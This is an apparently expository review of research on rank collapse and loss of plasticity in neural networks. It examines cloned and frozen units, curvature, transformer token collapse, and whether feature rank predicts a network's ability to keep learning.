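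Moalla and colleagues propose a feedback loop that could speed up the final collapse. PPO is meant to change the policy only slightly with each batch. Once an action's probability in some state has risen by, say, 20%, training on that state stops raising it further. This works only if training on one state has little effect on the others. Suppose the last hidden layer has only one live unit, with an activation of 1 in state A and 2 in state B. The actor chooses between two actions with equal probability. Raising the first action's probability in state A from 0.5 to the limit of 0.6 also raises it in state B to 0.69, an increase of 38%. The limit for state B can't prevent this, because the increase comes from training on state A.

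Low rank could lead to larger policy changes, which could damage the representation further. In the Phoenix runs, the policy exceeded its limits most when rank was very low. While rank was high, the group found no significant correlation between rank and how far the policy exceeded its limits. This feedback loop may therefore explain why the last stage is so sudden, but not why rank starts to decline.

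Sparse rewards make the critic more vulnerable to rank collapse. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the critic's rank collapsed before the actor's. We would expect this from Kumar's theory, because with few rewards the critic's targets consist almost entirely of its own predictions. When the two networks shared their hidden layers, the actor's representation collapsed as well.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on PPO, proves a limit on the approximate rank of the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. As the random variation in the agent's actions shrinks towards zero, this rank becomes at most the number of action dimensions times the batch size. For a robot with eight joints and a batch of 64, the limit is 512. Because the theorem is about curvature, it doesn't explain why activations lose rank.

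### Growing values and competing tasks

Rank can still collapse in more recent agents. *R2R2* (2026) reports that effective rank collapsed when TD7, an agent that also learns to predict its own next internal state, made 20 updates per step on a simulated humanoid.

Bu, Peng and colleagues separated falling rank from growing value estimates in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026). They trained SAC agents with unusually wide critics (2,048 units per layer), no normalisation and up to 16 updates per step. On a simulated cheetah, effective rank fell and more than three quarters of the critic's units became dormant, yet the value estimates stayed moderate and the agent kept improving. In most runs, rank was highest before training, so the measured collapse includes the drop when learning began.

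In other runs, the value estimates grew until training broke down. The group followed 24 of these runs closely, and rank began to shift in 14 of them, typically 500 steps after the value estimates started to climb. Growing estimates could lower effective rank by strengthening a few directions, as in the earlier example where one singular value reached 100,000. But the group took measurements only every 500 steps, so the order of events is uncertain. The cheetah's critic lost rank without that growth, so large value estimates can't be the only cause.

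Conflict between tasks may be another cause. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu et al., 2025) trained a single UniZero world model on eight Atari games at once. A world model is a network that predicts the results of actions so that an agent can plan ahead. The model learned Pong without trouble, but its scores on Seaquest and Chopper Command rose and then collapsed. At the same time, effective rank fell, many more units became dormant, and the internal state vectors grew much larger in magnitude.

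Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to competition between games. When the gradients from two games point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the easier games can outweigh the harder ones. To support this, they replaced parts of the model with a mixture of experts, which sends different inputs through different sub-networks. This kept more units active and the state vectors stable, but they published rank curves only for the original model.

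The experiment can't separate two possible causes of the collapse: competition between games and UniZero's use of its own outputs as training targets. UniZero bootstraps its value targets, and a slowly updated copy of its encoder supplies the targets for predicting the next state.

### Are moving targets to blame?

A common explanation is that the value network's training targets keep changing. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) says that the network must therefore repeatedly overwrite its features and eventually exhausts its capacity. Kumar's gridworld tests count against the simplest version of this idea. Rank did not collapse when the targets changed but were exact, and it did collapse even when the network was reinitialized in every round.

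*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the neural tangent kernel. A wide, randomly initialised network almost certainly has a full-rank kernel, which helps gradient descent fit any targets. In reinforcement learning, each round of training starts from the previous round's solution, so this guarantee no longer applies. The kernel could therefore lose rank, although the argument does not prove that it must.

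In their second mechanism, which doesn't involve rank, the gradient from new experience shrinks as the agent stores more episodes. If the agent has stored $k$ episodes and samples them equally, the newest one contributes only $1/k$ of the loss. The agent may therefore learn more slowly even if its representation is intact.

Bootstrapping can also build useful features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* for two-layer ReLU networks in a specially constructed family of tasks. Even when the targets came from a partly trained network, updating the hidden layer reduced prediction error more than updating the output layer alone.

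The theorem from Li and Zhang's group doesn't contradict Kumar's, because their setting uses a separate network for each step of an episode. Each network learns from the one for the following step, and the last learns from real rewards alone. No network learns from its own earlier outputs, so a network's loss of rank can't feed back into its own training.

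## How could low rank stop a network from learning, and why might it not recover?

Gradient descent can change the hidden layers and bring back missing directions, so low rank alone doesn't stop a network from learning. Recovery fails when the weights that need to change receive almost no gradient, or when several units always receive the same gradient. Researchers have proved that both can happen, but most of the proofs require exact conditions, such as units that are perfect copies of each other, that a small disturbance can break. It is less clear how often ordinary training meets those conditions.

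### When the output layer can't help

Suppose a network has a single ReLU unit, with a weight of 1 on each of two pixels, and an output weight of 1. A red patch is the input (1, 0) and a circle is (0, 1). The unit's activation is 1 for both images, so no output weight can give them different outputs. If the correct outputs are 2 and 0, the network outputs 1 for both, and its errors are −1 and +1. These errors cancel, so the gradient for the output weight is zero.

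The hidden weights still receive a gradient. With a loss of half the squared error, each image contributes

$$\text{error} \times \text{output weight} \times \text{slope of ReLU} \times \text{input}$$

and the two contributions add up to (−1, 1). A step of size 0.1 changes the hidden weights to 1.1 and 0.9, so the two images now have different activations. A single step has begun to repair the representation.

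The repair depends on every factor in that product. The hidden weights don't move if the output weight is zero or the unit is silent on both images, and if the output weight is 0.001, they move a thousand times more slowly than if it were 1. In a deeper network, the layer below may already give both images the same activations, and then only layers below that one can separate them. The artificial high-rank network that Wang and colleagues built never learns because it combines silent units with output weights of zero.

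### Frozen and cloned units

Joudaki and colleagues looked for sets of parameter values that gradient descent can't leave after entering. They require the gradient at every point of such a set to lie along the set. If the set is curved, a step of finite length could still land outside it, just as a straight step along a circle leaves the circle. The sets in their theorem are flat, so the result also holds for finite gradient steps on random batches.

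One such set contains frozen units, whose activation function has zero slope on every input, so their incoming weights never change. Dead ReLU units are frozen, and tanh units with very large weights are nearly frozen.

The theorem assumes that the unit stays frozen on every input it receives. A new task, changes in the layers below, or weight decay that shrinks the weights but not the biases can break this assumption. For example, a unit with a weight of −3 and a bias of 1 is inactive on an input of 1, because the sum is −2. Once decay has shrunk the weight to −0.5, the sum is 0.5 and the unit is active again.

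The other set contains cloned units, and a layer of two units is enough to prove the result. Let the incoming weights be $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the outgoing weights $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$\hat y = a_1\,\sigma(w_1\cdot x) + a_2\,\sigma(w_2\cdot x)$$

Write $e$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat y$. The gradients for unit $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = e\,a_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i} = e\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

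If $w_1 = w_2$ and $a_1 = a_2$, every factor is the same for both units. They receive equal updates on each example, and therefore on any batch, so they are still equal after the step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. The labels enter only through $e$, which both units share, so a new task can't separate them. Momentum and Adam can't separate the units either if their running averages start out equal for both.

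This proof requires equal outgoing weights. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens when a unit is split into copies that divide its outgoing weights unevenly. If one copy has 90% of the outgoing weight and the other 10%, the first copy's incoming weights receive a gradient nine times as large as the second's. The copies will usually differ after one step.

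In deeper networks, Joudaki and colleagues prove the result under a weaker condition than identical weights. Suppose two clones in one layer feed two clones in the next, with these weights:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each row and each column adds up to 1, so both receiving units have the same weighted sum and both sending units get the same error signal. All four weights then have the same gradient. They keep their differences, but the units stay identical. (The group says that weight decay might break some of these symmetries. If it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, however, the row and column sums stay equal and the clones survive.)

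A layer of cloned pairs therefore learns like a layer half as wide. If the units in every layer form groups of $n$ clones, gradient descent can adjust only about $1/n^2$ as many independent weights. This loss of capacity hurts learning only if the narrower network is too small for the new task.

### Breaking the copies apart

To test the theorem, Joudaki and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, then doubled its width by copying every unit and rescaling the weights so that the activations stayed the same. They trained the wide network for another 500 passes and measured how well the average of each cloned pair explained the variation in individual units. With plain SGD, the clones stayed alike and the wide network kept following the original one. With Adam, the wide network learned differently, but its clones also stayed alike.

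Dropout separated the clones because it often turns off one unit of a pair and leaves the other on. Random noise in the gradients also separated them. In fully connected networks, one step with noise at 1% of the gradient norm was enough to start an escape, and stronger noise generally made the escape faster. Vision transformers could also escape after a small disturbance, but they didn't move far from the cloned state.

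The noise was larger than 0.01 suggests. By the group's formula, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 1% of the gradient's norm. Doubling their default fully connected network gives 256 by 256 weight matrices, so the norm of the noise on one matrix would be at least 2.5 times the norm of that matrix's gradient. Still, one noisy step among many is a mild intervention, and its effect shows that exact clones can be unstable.

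After a disturbance, gradient descent pulls cloned units back together if the loss curves upwards in every direction away from the cloned state, but the units can separate if it curves downwards in some directions. Joudaki and colleagues report that the cloned states in their experiments were often unstable or had some directions of escape, although they don't offer a full theory of when this happens. They also found that dropout separated artificial clones but could be of little use or even harmful on their drifting regression problem. Dohare and colleagues had found that a network with dropout lost more plasticity than one without it, so exact clones are unlikely to be the main cause of the loss of plasticity in that case.

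### Nearly identical units

Ordinary training produces near-copies far more often than exact copies. Gradient descent can in principle separate near-copies, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* that SGD can fail to do so for a very long time.

They studied a network with two ReLU units, no biases and inputs spread evenly over a disc. The first task depends on only one direction, so training turns both units towards it. The second task is to output the distance from the centre, which the network does best when its units point in opposite directions. Two units that point the same way have a loss of at least 0.59, while well-separated units get below 0.27. They counted a network as recovered when its loss fell to 0.4.

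If the angle between the units is $\delta$ radians, exactly one of them is active on a fraction $\delta/\pi$ of the inputs. Near the cloned state, only these inputs push the units apart. On all other inputs, weight decay makes the updates pull them slightly closer together on average. After training on the first task for a time $T$ with weight decay $\lambda$, the angle is roughly proportional to $e^{-\lambda T}$.

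With a weight decay of 0.05 and $T = 400$, an angle that started at one radian would shrink to about two billionths of a radian. The units would then disagree on about one input in 1.5 billion. Gradient descent on the whole distribution includes these inputs at every step, weighted by their tiny probability, so the angle grows by a steady percentage and the network recovers. SGD with batches of 16 and a step size of 0.001 draws 3.2 million inputs in 200,000 steps, so it will probably never draw one that separates the units.

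The simulations matched this prediction. Zhao and colleagues started SGD and full gradient descent from the same 64 trained networks.

| Time on the first task | Recovered with SGD | Recovered with full gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 59 | 64 |
| 300 | 20 | 64 |
| 400 | 7 | 64 |

In each of the seven late recoveries, one unit of the pair had become so weak that its direction barely moved, so the two never became near-copies.

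Larger batches helped because they were more likely to contain an input that separates the units. In one set of runs, increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 raised the recovery rate from 8% to 94%. Longer training helped much less, because weight decay kept reducing the angle and made those inputs even rarer. When the group turned off weight decay during the second task, more networks recovered as training continued.

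These results also explain why the noise in SGD doesn't break the symmetry as the noise in the cloning experiments did. Joudaki and colleagues added independent noise to every weight, which pushes two copies in different directions, while noise from random batches affects both copies in nearly the same way. Counting dead units wouldn't reveal the problem, since each unit stays active on half of all inputs.

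The proof covers only two units. In a wider network, other units could learn the new task while the pair stayed nearly identical, so a few near-copies would not necessarily stop the network from learning. The result is most useful as a warning about theories that use the average gradient, which can predict a quick recovery that SGD almost never achieves.

### Do nonlinear layers lead to these traps?

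Joudaki and colleagues also proposed an explanation of why frozen and cloned units appear. It begins with a theorem that nonlinear functions raise rank. If the weighted sums of two units follow a joint normal distribution, applying a nonlinear activation function to them brings their correlation closer to zero or leaves it unchanged. For ReLU, a correlation of 0.3 becomes about 0.24.

Less correlated units have a higher participation ratio once each unit has been scaled to the same variance. The theorem gives a minimum for the increase:

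$$\frac{\text{PR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{PR}_{\text{before}}} \ge 1 + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{i\ne j} C_{ij}^2\,(1-C_{ij}^2)}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ is the factor by which the activation function scales very small correlations. For a linear function, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is zero. For ReLU, $\alpha$ is about 0.73 and $\gamma$ is about 0.15. In a layer of 512 units where every pair of units has a correlation of 0.3, the participation ratio is about 10.9 before ReLU. The theorem guarantees at least 12.4 after ReLU, and the actual value is about 16.7.

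The guaranteed increase is zero if the function is linear or if every correlation is 0, 1 or −1. Perfect copies stay identical, so the activation function can't restore the directions they have lost. ReLU does, however, change a correlation of −1 to about −0.47, which is why the weighted sums in the example from Sanyal and colleagues had rank 1 but the activations had rank 2.

The theorem describes one pass through an activation function, and the next layer's weights can lower the rank again. Joudaki and colleagues use neural collapse to connect the theorem to the traps. They argue that if the rank has stopped changing and the layer is still nonlinear, the sum in the theorem must be zero, so the units must be either uncorrelated or copies of one another (possibly with opposite signs).

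This inference doesn't follow, because rank can stay constant during training and still be higher after the activation function than before it. The layer in the last example could have a participation ratio of 10.9 before ReLU and 16.7 after it at every training step.

Neural collapse can also occur without any clones. Here are the activations of six units for three classes, with every image in a class collapsed to the same row:

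| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ships | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting each unit's mean leaves the three rows equal in length and 120 degrees apart, as neural collapse requires. The centred representation has rank 2, but no unit is dead and no two units are the same.

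Near-copies are harder to avoid when a very wide layer has very few directions. With two directions, 512 units spread evenly around a circle would be 0.7 degrees from their neighbours. With ten classes and nine directions, thousands of units could all be at least 18 degrees apart, which is roughly the angle below which the group counts two units as duplicates, so low rank doesn't always produce duplicates.

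The argument about frozen units has a similar gap. Making a ReLU unit's bias more negative increases $\gamma$, so the activation function raises rank more. It also makes the unit active on fewer inputs, only 2.3% of them when the bias is two standard deviations below zero. Joudaki and colleagues conclude that training for diverse features pushes units towards freezing. But the loss has no term that rewards a high $\gamma$, and they demonstrated the trade-off by calculating the properties of activation functions, not by tracking units during training. Also, a unit that is active on 2.3% of inputs still receives gradients from them.

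Chen, Kunin and colleagues found large clusters of similar units in ordinary image networks, which is better evidence that training creates copies. The theorem about exact clones is sound, but the theory of how they arise is incomplete.

### Too few curved directions

A network can also learn slowly without any exact trap, if small steps can reduce only a few patterns of error. Prakash and colleagues make this precise with the neural tangent kernel, $G$. They first simplify a ReLU network by fixing which units are active on which inputs. With squared error and step size $\eta$, the vector $r$ of errors on all the training examples then changes as

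$$r^{(k+1)} = (I - \eta G)\,r^{(k)}$$

Each eigenvector of $G$ is a pattern of errors across the examples. If its eigenvalue is $\lambda$, then $k$ steps multiply that part of the error by $(1-\eta\lambda)^k$. With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the error falls very unevenly:

| Eigenvalue | Error left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

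The group calls a direction fast if training shrinks its error below a chosen fraction within the available steps. For a fraction of 0.1%, the eigenvalue here would have to be at least 0.69. A network can learn a new task in time only if its initial error is small or lies almost entirely in fast directions. Fewer fast directions make this less likely, but a few are enough if they match the new task.

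For shuffled-pixel tasks, the group proves that shuffling the pixels again does not change the kernel of an infinitely wide, newly initialised network, so any loss of directions in which the network learns quickly must come from earlier training.

The kernel $JJ^{\top}$ is related to the curvature of the loss through the Hessian. Let $J$ contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and let $C$ contain the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The main part of the Hessian, $J^{\top}CJ$, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $C^{1/2}JJ^{\top}C^{1/2}$, which is the kernel weighted by $C$. This equivalence does not cover the second part of the Hessian, which depends on how the outputs curve as the weights change.

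Feature rank enters one layer at a time. If none of the activations entering a layer have any component along a direction $v$, then changing the layer's weights along $v$ has no effect on its output. Those changes receive no gradient and have no curvature. More generally, Prakash and colleagues approximate the curvature for each layer as a product of two tables,

$$\Big(\text{average of } h h^{\top}\Big) \otimes \Big(\text{average of } \delta\delta^{\top}\Big)$$

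where $h$ is the list of activations entering the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient at its weighted sums. The rank of this product is the product of the two ranks. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, activations of rank 10 and gradients of rank 10 would give 100 curved directions among 10,000 weights. Halving the rank of the activations would halve that number to 50. This reasoning led the group to propose a penalty on low effective rank, combined with weight decay.

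The approximation treats activations and backpropagated gradients as if they were independent. It also describes each layer separately, and fewer curved directions in one layer don't necessarily prevent another layer from learning the task.

Flat directions can also be harmless. Sareen and colleagues proved that splitting units at a perfect solution adds flat directions and only rescales the curvature in the others. In one test, a network with three hidden units learned to match one with two. It had two extra flat directions, and its eigenvalues were within 0.2% of the prediction. The larger network could still represent everything the smaller one could, so a larger share of flat directions doesn't by itself mean that a network has lost any ability.

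For classification, a network can also learn quickly when the curvature is low. Suppose a two-class network gives a score of −7 to an image that should have a positive score. It gives the correct class a probability of only 0.0009, so the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is also about 0.0009. But the gradient is almost 1. With a kernel value of 1 and steps of 0.1, the score would reach zero after about 80 steps, although judging by the curvature alone, we would expect it to barely move. The formula that uses the weighted kernel works best near the solution, and a network may start a new task far from it.

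The theory has support from experiments as well as formulas. In a simplified network 1,000 units wide, training accuracy on shuffled digits rose and fell with the number of fast directions. Starting with low-rank features made the loss of plasticity worse. In ordinary convolutional networks on Continual ImageNet, Prakash and colleagues measured the Hessian at the start of each task. The eigenvalues were well spread out on early tasks but concentrated near zero before the networks failed to learn. The group claims that this collapse causes the failure, but describes that claim as empirical. Its proofs cover what happens once the fast directions have disappeared and do not explain why training removes them.

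### When all the tokens look alike

The collapse of token vectors within one text is a separate problem from low rank across inputs, but it is a clear example of a missing gradient.

Dong and colleagues explain why the collapse speeds up with depth when a network consists only of attention layers. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, followed by a linear map. It chooses the weights by comparing tokens, so similar tokens lead to similar weights, and averaging then makes the tokens more similar still. Let $R_L$ be what remains after $L$ layers when a common vector has been subtracted from every token. They prove that

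$$\|R_L\| \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\|R_0\|^{3^L}$$

where $c$ depends on the sizes of the weights, the number of attention heads and the width of each head. With $c = 1$ and a starting difference of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse, and skip connections can prevent it.

Skip connections may not be enough to prevent rank collapse in very deep networks. In an analysis that treats the feed-forward layers as linear, Noci and colleagues show that tokens in a newly initialised transformer become perfectly aligned as its depth approaches infinity. Multiplying what each layer adds to the skip connection by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, preserves some of the differences between tokens at any depth.

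Collapsed tokens take away the gradient that would teach attention to separate them. The query and key weights determine how much each token contributes to the average. If every token has the same vector $x$, the average is

$$\sum_j a_j x = x$$

for any weights $a_j$ that add up to 1. Changing the query and key weights therefore has no effect on the output, and their gradient is zero. Noci and colleagues prove this for a newly initialised transformer whose attention is uniform. The value weights, which transform the tokens before the averaging, can still receive a gradient. Layers below the collapse may also be able to learn and restore some differences, but in the group's translation experiments this was harder in deeper networks.

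### An induced collapse in small transformers

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, asked whether transformers could recover if this collapse happened during training. They deliberately caused it in language models with 9 to 11 million parameters and 12 or 24 blocks. They trained each model normally for 1,500 steps, then caused the collapse by reducing the strength of its skip connections from 1 to 0.02 over the next 1,500.

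The stable rank of the token vectors in the last block, measured after subtracting their average, fell below 1.5, and attention became almost uniform. The loss rose to about 7.6 nats (natural units of information), which is what a model would get by predicting tokens only from how often each one occurs. Healthy models trained on the same data had losses 1.7 to 1.9 nats lower. Once the collapse had settled, none of the 18 affected models recovered during another 4,000 steps without treatment.

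The pair first tried adding terms to the loss that rewarded differences between tokens. The gradient of one term fades as the tokens become identical, while the gradient of another, called a hinge, stays roughly constant. Measured over all the weights, the hinge's gradient was about 9% as large as the main task's. None of the added terms restored the rank, even when the hinge was ten times stronger and exempt from the usual limit on gradient size. The skip connections stayed at 0.02 in all these runs, so the original cause of the collapse was still present.

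The gradients explain the failure. In 17 of the 18 collapsed models, the query and key weights of every block received a task gradient below one millionth, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy models. The hinge's gradient was large in the first block but almost zero in the last. By the end of training, the hinge had raised the rank in the first block to between 8 and 9, but the rank in the middle of the network was only 1.6 to 2.7 because later blocks had averaged away the differences that the first block had regained.

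Restoring the skip connections worked much better. When their strength returned gradually to 1, all 18 models recovered their rank. In another test, Hofmann and Mäder set the strength back to 1 in a single step, and the gradient on the query and key weights rose by a factor of at least about ten million before any weight had changed. In most models, however, the rank recovered only with further training.

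The collapse appeared at a strength of 0.02 to 0.03, but returning to that strength didn't reverse it. When the strength rose gradually, each model needed at least 12 times the value at which it had collapsed in order to recover. In the main set of eight models, switching immediately to 0.3 restored the rank in seven, while switching to 0.1 restored it in only two.

Delay made recovery harder. After 500 more steps in the collapsed state, the same switch to 0.3 worked in only two of the eight models, and with 24 blocks it never worked after any delay. The pair don't know what changes during this time. Attention stayed equally uniform, so its uniformity can't explain the difference.

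The models also didn't regain their full performance. In all 42 runs where restoring the skip connections brought the rank back, the final loss was still 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of a healthy model after the same number of steps. Some of this gap may come from the training time lost during the collapse.

A temporary rise in the learning rate produced a different kind of collapse. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the rate by 16 for 200 steps in eight healthy models, leaving the skip connections intact. The rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps, but the query and key weights kept a small, usable gradient. All eight models recovered their rank without treatment after 1,110 to 3,540 steps, though their final loss was 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than that of copies trained without the increase. When the rate was multiplied by 32 instead, the rank rose slowly but didn't recover within 4,000 steps.

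These results support the idea that recovery needs a gradient on the right weights. But among the eight models that recovered from the milder burst, the size of that gradient had almost no relation to recovery time (rank correlation −0.10), while the increase in loss had a strong one (0.79). The more persistent collapse also required very weak skip connections, which ordinary language models don't have. With the skip connections intact, neither much stronger weight decay nor larger starting weights made the tokens collapse.

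## Does rank predict whether a network can still learn?

Among checkpoints of one small network, those with higher rank usually learn a new task more easily. Rank is a much less reliable predictor of learning ability across networks that differ in activation function, learning rate or regularisation, and a network with almost full rank can be unable to learn at all.

Claims about how rank relates to learning vary in strength. The weakest is that low rank and poor learning tend to occur together. A stronger claim is that a network's current rank predicts how well it will learn later. The strongest is that low rank causes poor learning, so raising it would help. Rank could predict poor learning without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Researchers can test the first two claims by measuring networks, but testing the third requires changing the rank.

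Papers sometimes show only that low rank and poor performance occur together, but word this as a stronger claim. Sun and colleagues describe higher effective or stable rank as good for plasticity. Pu and colleagues saw effective rank fall as their model's score collapsed, and they treat this as evidence that a collapsed representation caused the drop in score. Joudaki and colleagues are more careful here and report only that worse performance and lower diversity appeared together.

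Testing plasticity directly takes a lot of computation, so a predictor that takes less would be useful. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) paused training every 5,000 steps and trained copies of the network on ten new problems for 2,000 steps each, so the tests took four times as many steps as the training itself. Measuring rank takes one pass over a few hundred or a few thousand inputs.

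### Rank and game scores

In 2022, Gulcehre and colleagues tested whether networks trained on recorded Atari play score better when their threshold rank is higher. Scores measure how well an agent plays now, not how well it could learn something new, so these results are only indirect evidence about plasticity.

In a narrow set of networks trained with one algorithm, batches of 32 and a few learning rates, those with higher rank tended to score better. With other models and a wider range of settings included, the relation disappeared and almost reversed. Some low-rank networks scored as well as the best in the narrow set, and some high-rank networks scored badly.

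The learning rate alone could produce the correlation in the narrow set, because a learning rate that is too low or too high lowers both rank and score. Other changes affect rank but not the score. For example, using tanh instead of ReLU raised rank without improving the score. DQNs scored higher than networks trained to imitate the recorded player, despite having a much lower rank.

A network's score can also fall while its rank holds steady or rises. In one experiment, the group trained an agent for 50 million frames and then copied it. The original stopped learning and only generated data for the copy to train on. With Q-learning, the copy's rank stayed level while its score collapsed. With Monte Carlo returns as targets, its rank rose but its score still dropped, though less than with Q-learning in most games.

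### Why the "treatment effect" isn't causal

The activation function made a large difference to the correlation. Gulcehre's group trained 256 configurations on two games, Asterix and Gravitar, then split the networks at a chosen rank and compared the average scores of the two groups. With the split at the 75th percentile, the high-rank networks had the following advantage in normalised score (with 95% confidence intervals):

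| Game | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.112 ± 0.040 | −0.005 ± 0.006 |
| Gravitar | 1.105 ± 0.256 | 0.242 ± 0.167 |

The group used four different cut-offs. All eight comparisons for ReLU were statistically significant, but only three of the eight for tanh were.

Gulcehre and colleagues call this difference an "average treatment effect", a term from randomised trials. Such trials assign treatment at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. The researchers instead grouped the networks by the rank each ended up with, so the groups could differ in other ways too.

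Suppose half the networks have a good learning rate and reach a rank of 100 and a score of 1.0. The other half have a learning rate that is too high, which leaves them with a rank of 10 and a score of 0.2. The "treatment effect" of high rank would be 0.8, even if rank had no influence on the score. Gulcehre's group acknowledges this problem and lists dead units and weight size among the possible hidden causes. The term "treatment effect" is easier to defend for the effect of tanh on rank, because the researchers chose the activation function.

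They also tried using rank to choose between networks. For each of nine games, they trained ReLU networks at 12 learning rates and picked the network with the highest threshold rank or the fewest dead units. They measured each choice by its regret, which is how far the chosen network falls short of the best one.

| Training length | Regret, highest rank | Regret, fewest dead units |
|---|---|---|
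| 2 million steps | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.45 ± 0.11 |
| 20 million steps | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.12 |

Rank seems to have been the better predictor early on. Dead units seem to have been the better predictor later, when rank had collapsed at most learning rates and no longer separated good networks from bad ones. The standard errors are large, so this comparison is only suggestive. A developer would also need to know in advance which measure to rely on.

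### A correlation that changes sign

To measure plasticity itself, Lyle and colleagues built small reinforcement-learning problems from image collections. The agent sees a picture from one of ten classes and picks one of ten actions. The first version rewards the agent when its action matches the class. The second gives the images random labels. The third rewards only a correct answer on the last class, which the agent reaches by answering correctly on the others.

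To test a network's plasticity, they trained a copy of it to fit an arbitrary function of the images:

$$g(x) = a + \sin\!\big(10^5 f(x;\omega_0)\big)$$

Here $f(x;\omega_0)$ is the output of a different, randomly initialised network. Multiplying that output by 100,000 gives even similar images unrelated targets. The constant $a$ is the tested network's current average prediction, so an older network doesn't first have to shift all its outputs. Plasticity is the variance of the targets minus the copy's final loss. The variance of such a sine wave is about 0.5, so a copy that ends with a loss of 0.1 has a plasticity of about 0.4.

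Across 128 DQNs trained with different tasks, image sets, optimisers and random seeds, feature rank correlated positively with plasticity under some reward schemes and negatively under others. Plasticity's correlations with weight size, weight-matrix rank and feature sparsity also changed sign. All the correlations were weak.

A correlation that reverses between experiments does not rule out rank as a cause, though Lyle's group argues that it does because a real cause should correlate consistently. Higher rank could help slightly in every task but, in one of them, coincide with large weights that do more harm than the rank does good. The correlation in that task would be negative even though the effect of rank was positive.

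The reversal is more damaging to rank as a predictor, because someone facing a new task wouldn't know whether to prefer the network with higher or lower rank. The group also found that networks that had lost plasticity learned the test functions more slowly, rather than getting stuck early at a high loss. It attributes this to changes in the shape of the loss, a view related to the curvature theory.

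### High rank without plasticity, and low rank with it

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, looked for direct counterexamples. They repeatedly shuffled the labels on 1,280 images of handwritten digits. Each shuffle was a new task, and the network had 200 passes through the images to memorise the new labels. Even a linear classifier can do this, since it has 7,840 weights for 1,280 images. They ran each version 30 times and counted plasticity as lost if the end-of-task error rose from one task to the next.

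With ReLU units, the threshold rank of the last hidden layer fell and the error rose, as the usual account predicts. With tanh units, rank also fell at first, but the error stayed low. When the group ran more tasks, the tanh network lost plasticity while its rank stayed constant.

The group also trained a network with leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope instead of zero on negative inputs. They added a penalty that favours equal singular values:

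$$\sigma_1^2(\Phi) - \sigma_d^2(\Phi)$$

The penalty kept the rank high, but the network still lost plasticity. Both its rank and its error rose between the fifth and tenth tasks.

On larger benchmarks, penalties on the weights preserved plasticity, although rank often fell. Only on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels did rank rise. Together, these experiments cover every combination of rank and plasticity:

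| | Plasticity kept | Plasticity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rank fell | tanh, early tasks; weight penalties on some benchmarks | ReLU |
| Rank stayed level or rose | Weight penalties, CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels | tanh, later tasks; leaky ReLU with the rank penalty |

The tanh result alone doesn't prove that rank is irrelevant. The network's rank fell early and it lost plasticity later, so the fall in rank could have done harm that took many tasks to appear. But anyone monitoring rank would have been warned while the network was still learning well, and would have seen no further change when it began to fail. Delayed harm from a fall in rank can't explain the leaky ReLU result, because that network's rank stayed high.

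These networks were memorising random labels, which is a severe test of trainability but does not measure accuracy on new images. The counterexamples still show that plasticity does not always follow rank.

### A network with rank 98 that can't learn

The examples so far are experimental, but the artificial network that Wang and colleagues constructed, mentioned earlier, provides a proof. They measure trainability by the share of the loss that $k$ gradient steps remove:

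$$\mathcal{G}^{(k)} = \frac{L(\theta_0) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_k)]}{L(\theta_0)}$$

If 100 steps reduce the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the 100-step gain is 25%. Dividing by the initial loss makes the comparison fairer when a network starts with a low loss and can reduce it only a little.

In a version of their construction with 100 possible inputs, input 1 has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, input 2 has a 1 in the second position, and so on. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases. The first unit has a weight of 0.5 on position 1 and −1 on every other position, the second has 0.5 on position 2 and −1 elsewhere, and so on up to the 98th. Any further units have weights of −1 on every position. All the output weights are zero.

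The task is to output 1 on input 99, −1 on input 100 and 0 on everything else.

| Input | Active hidden units | Output | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 98 | One, different for each input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | None | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 100 | None | 0 | −1 | 1 |

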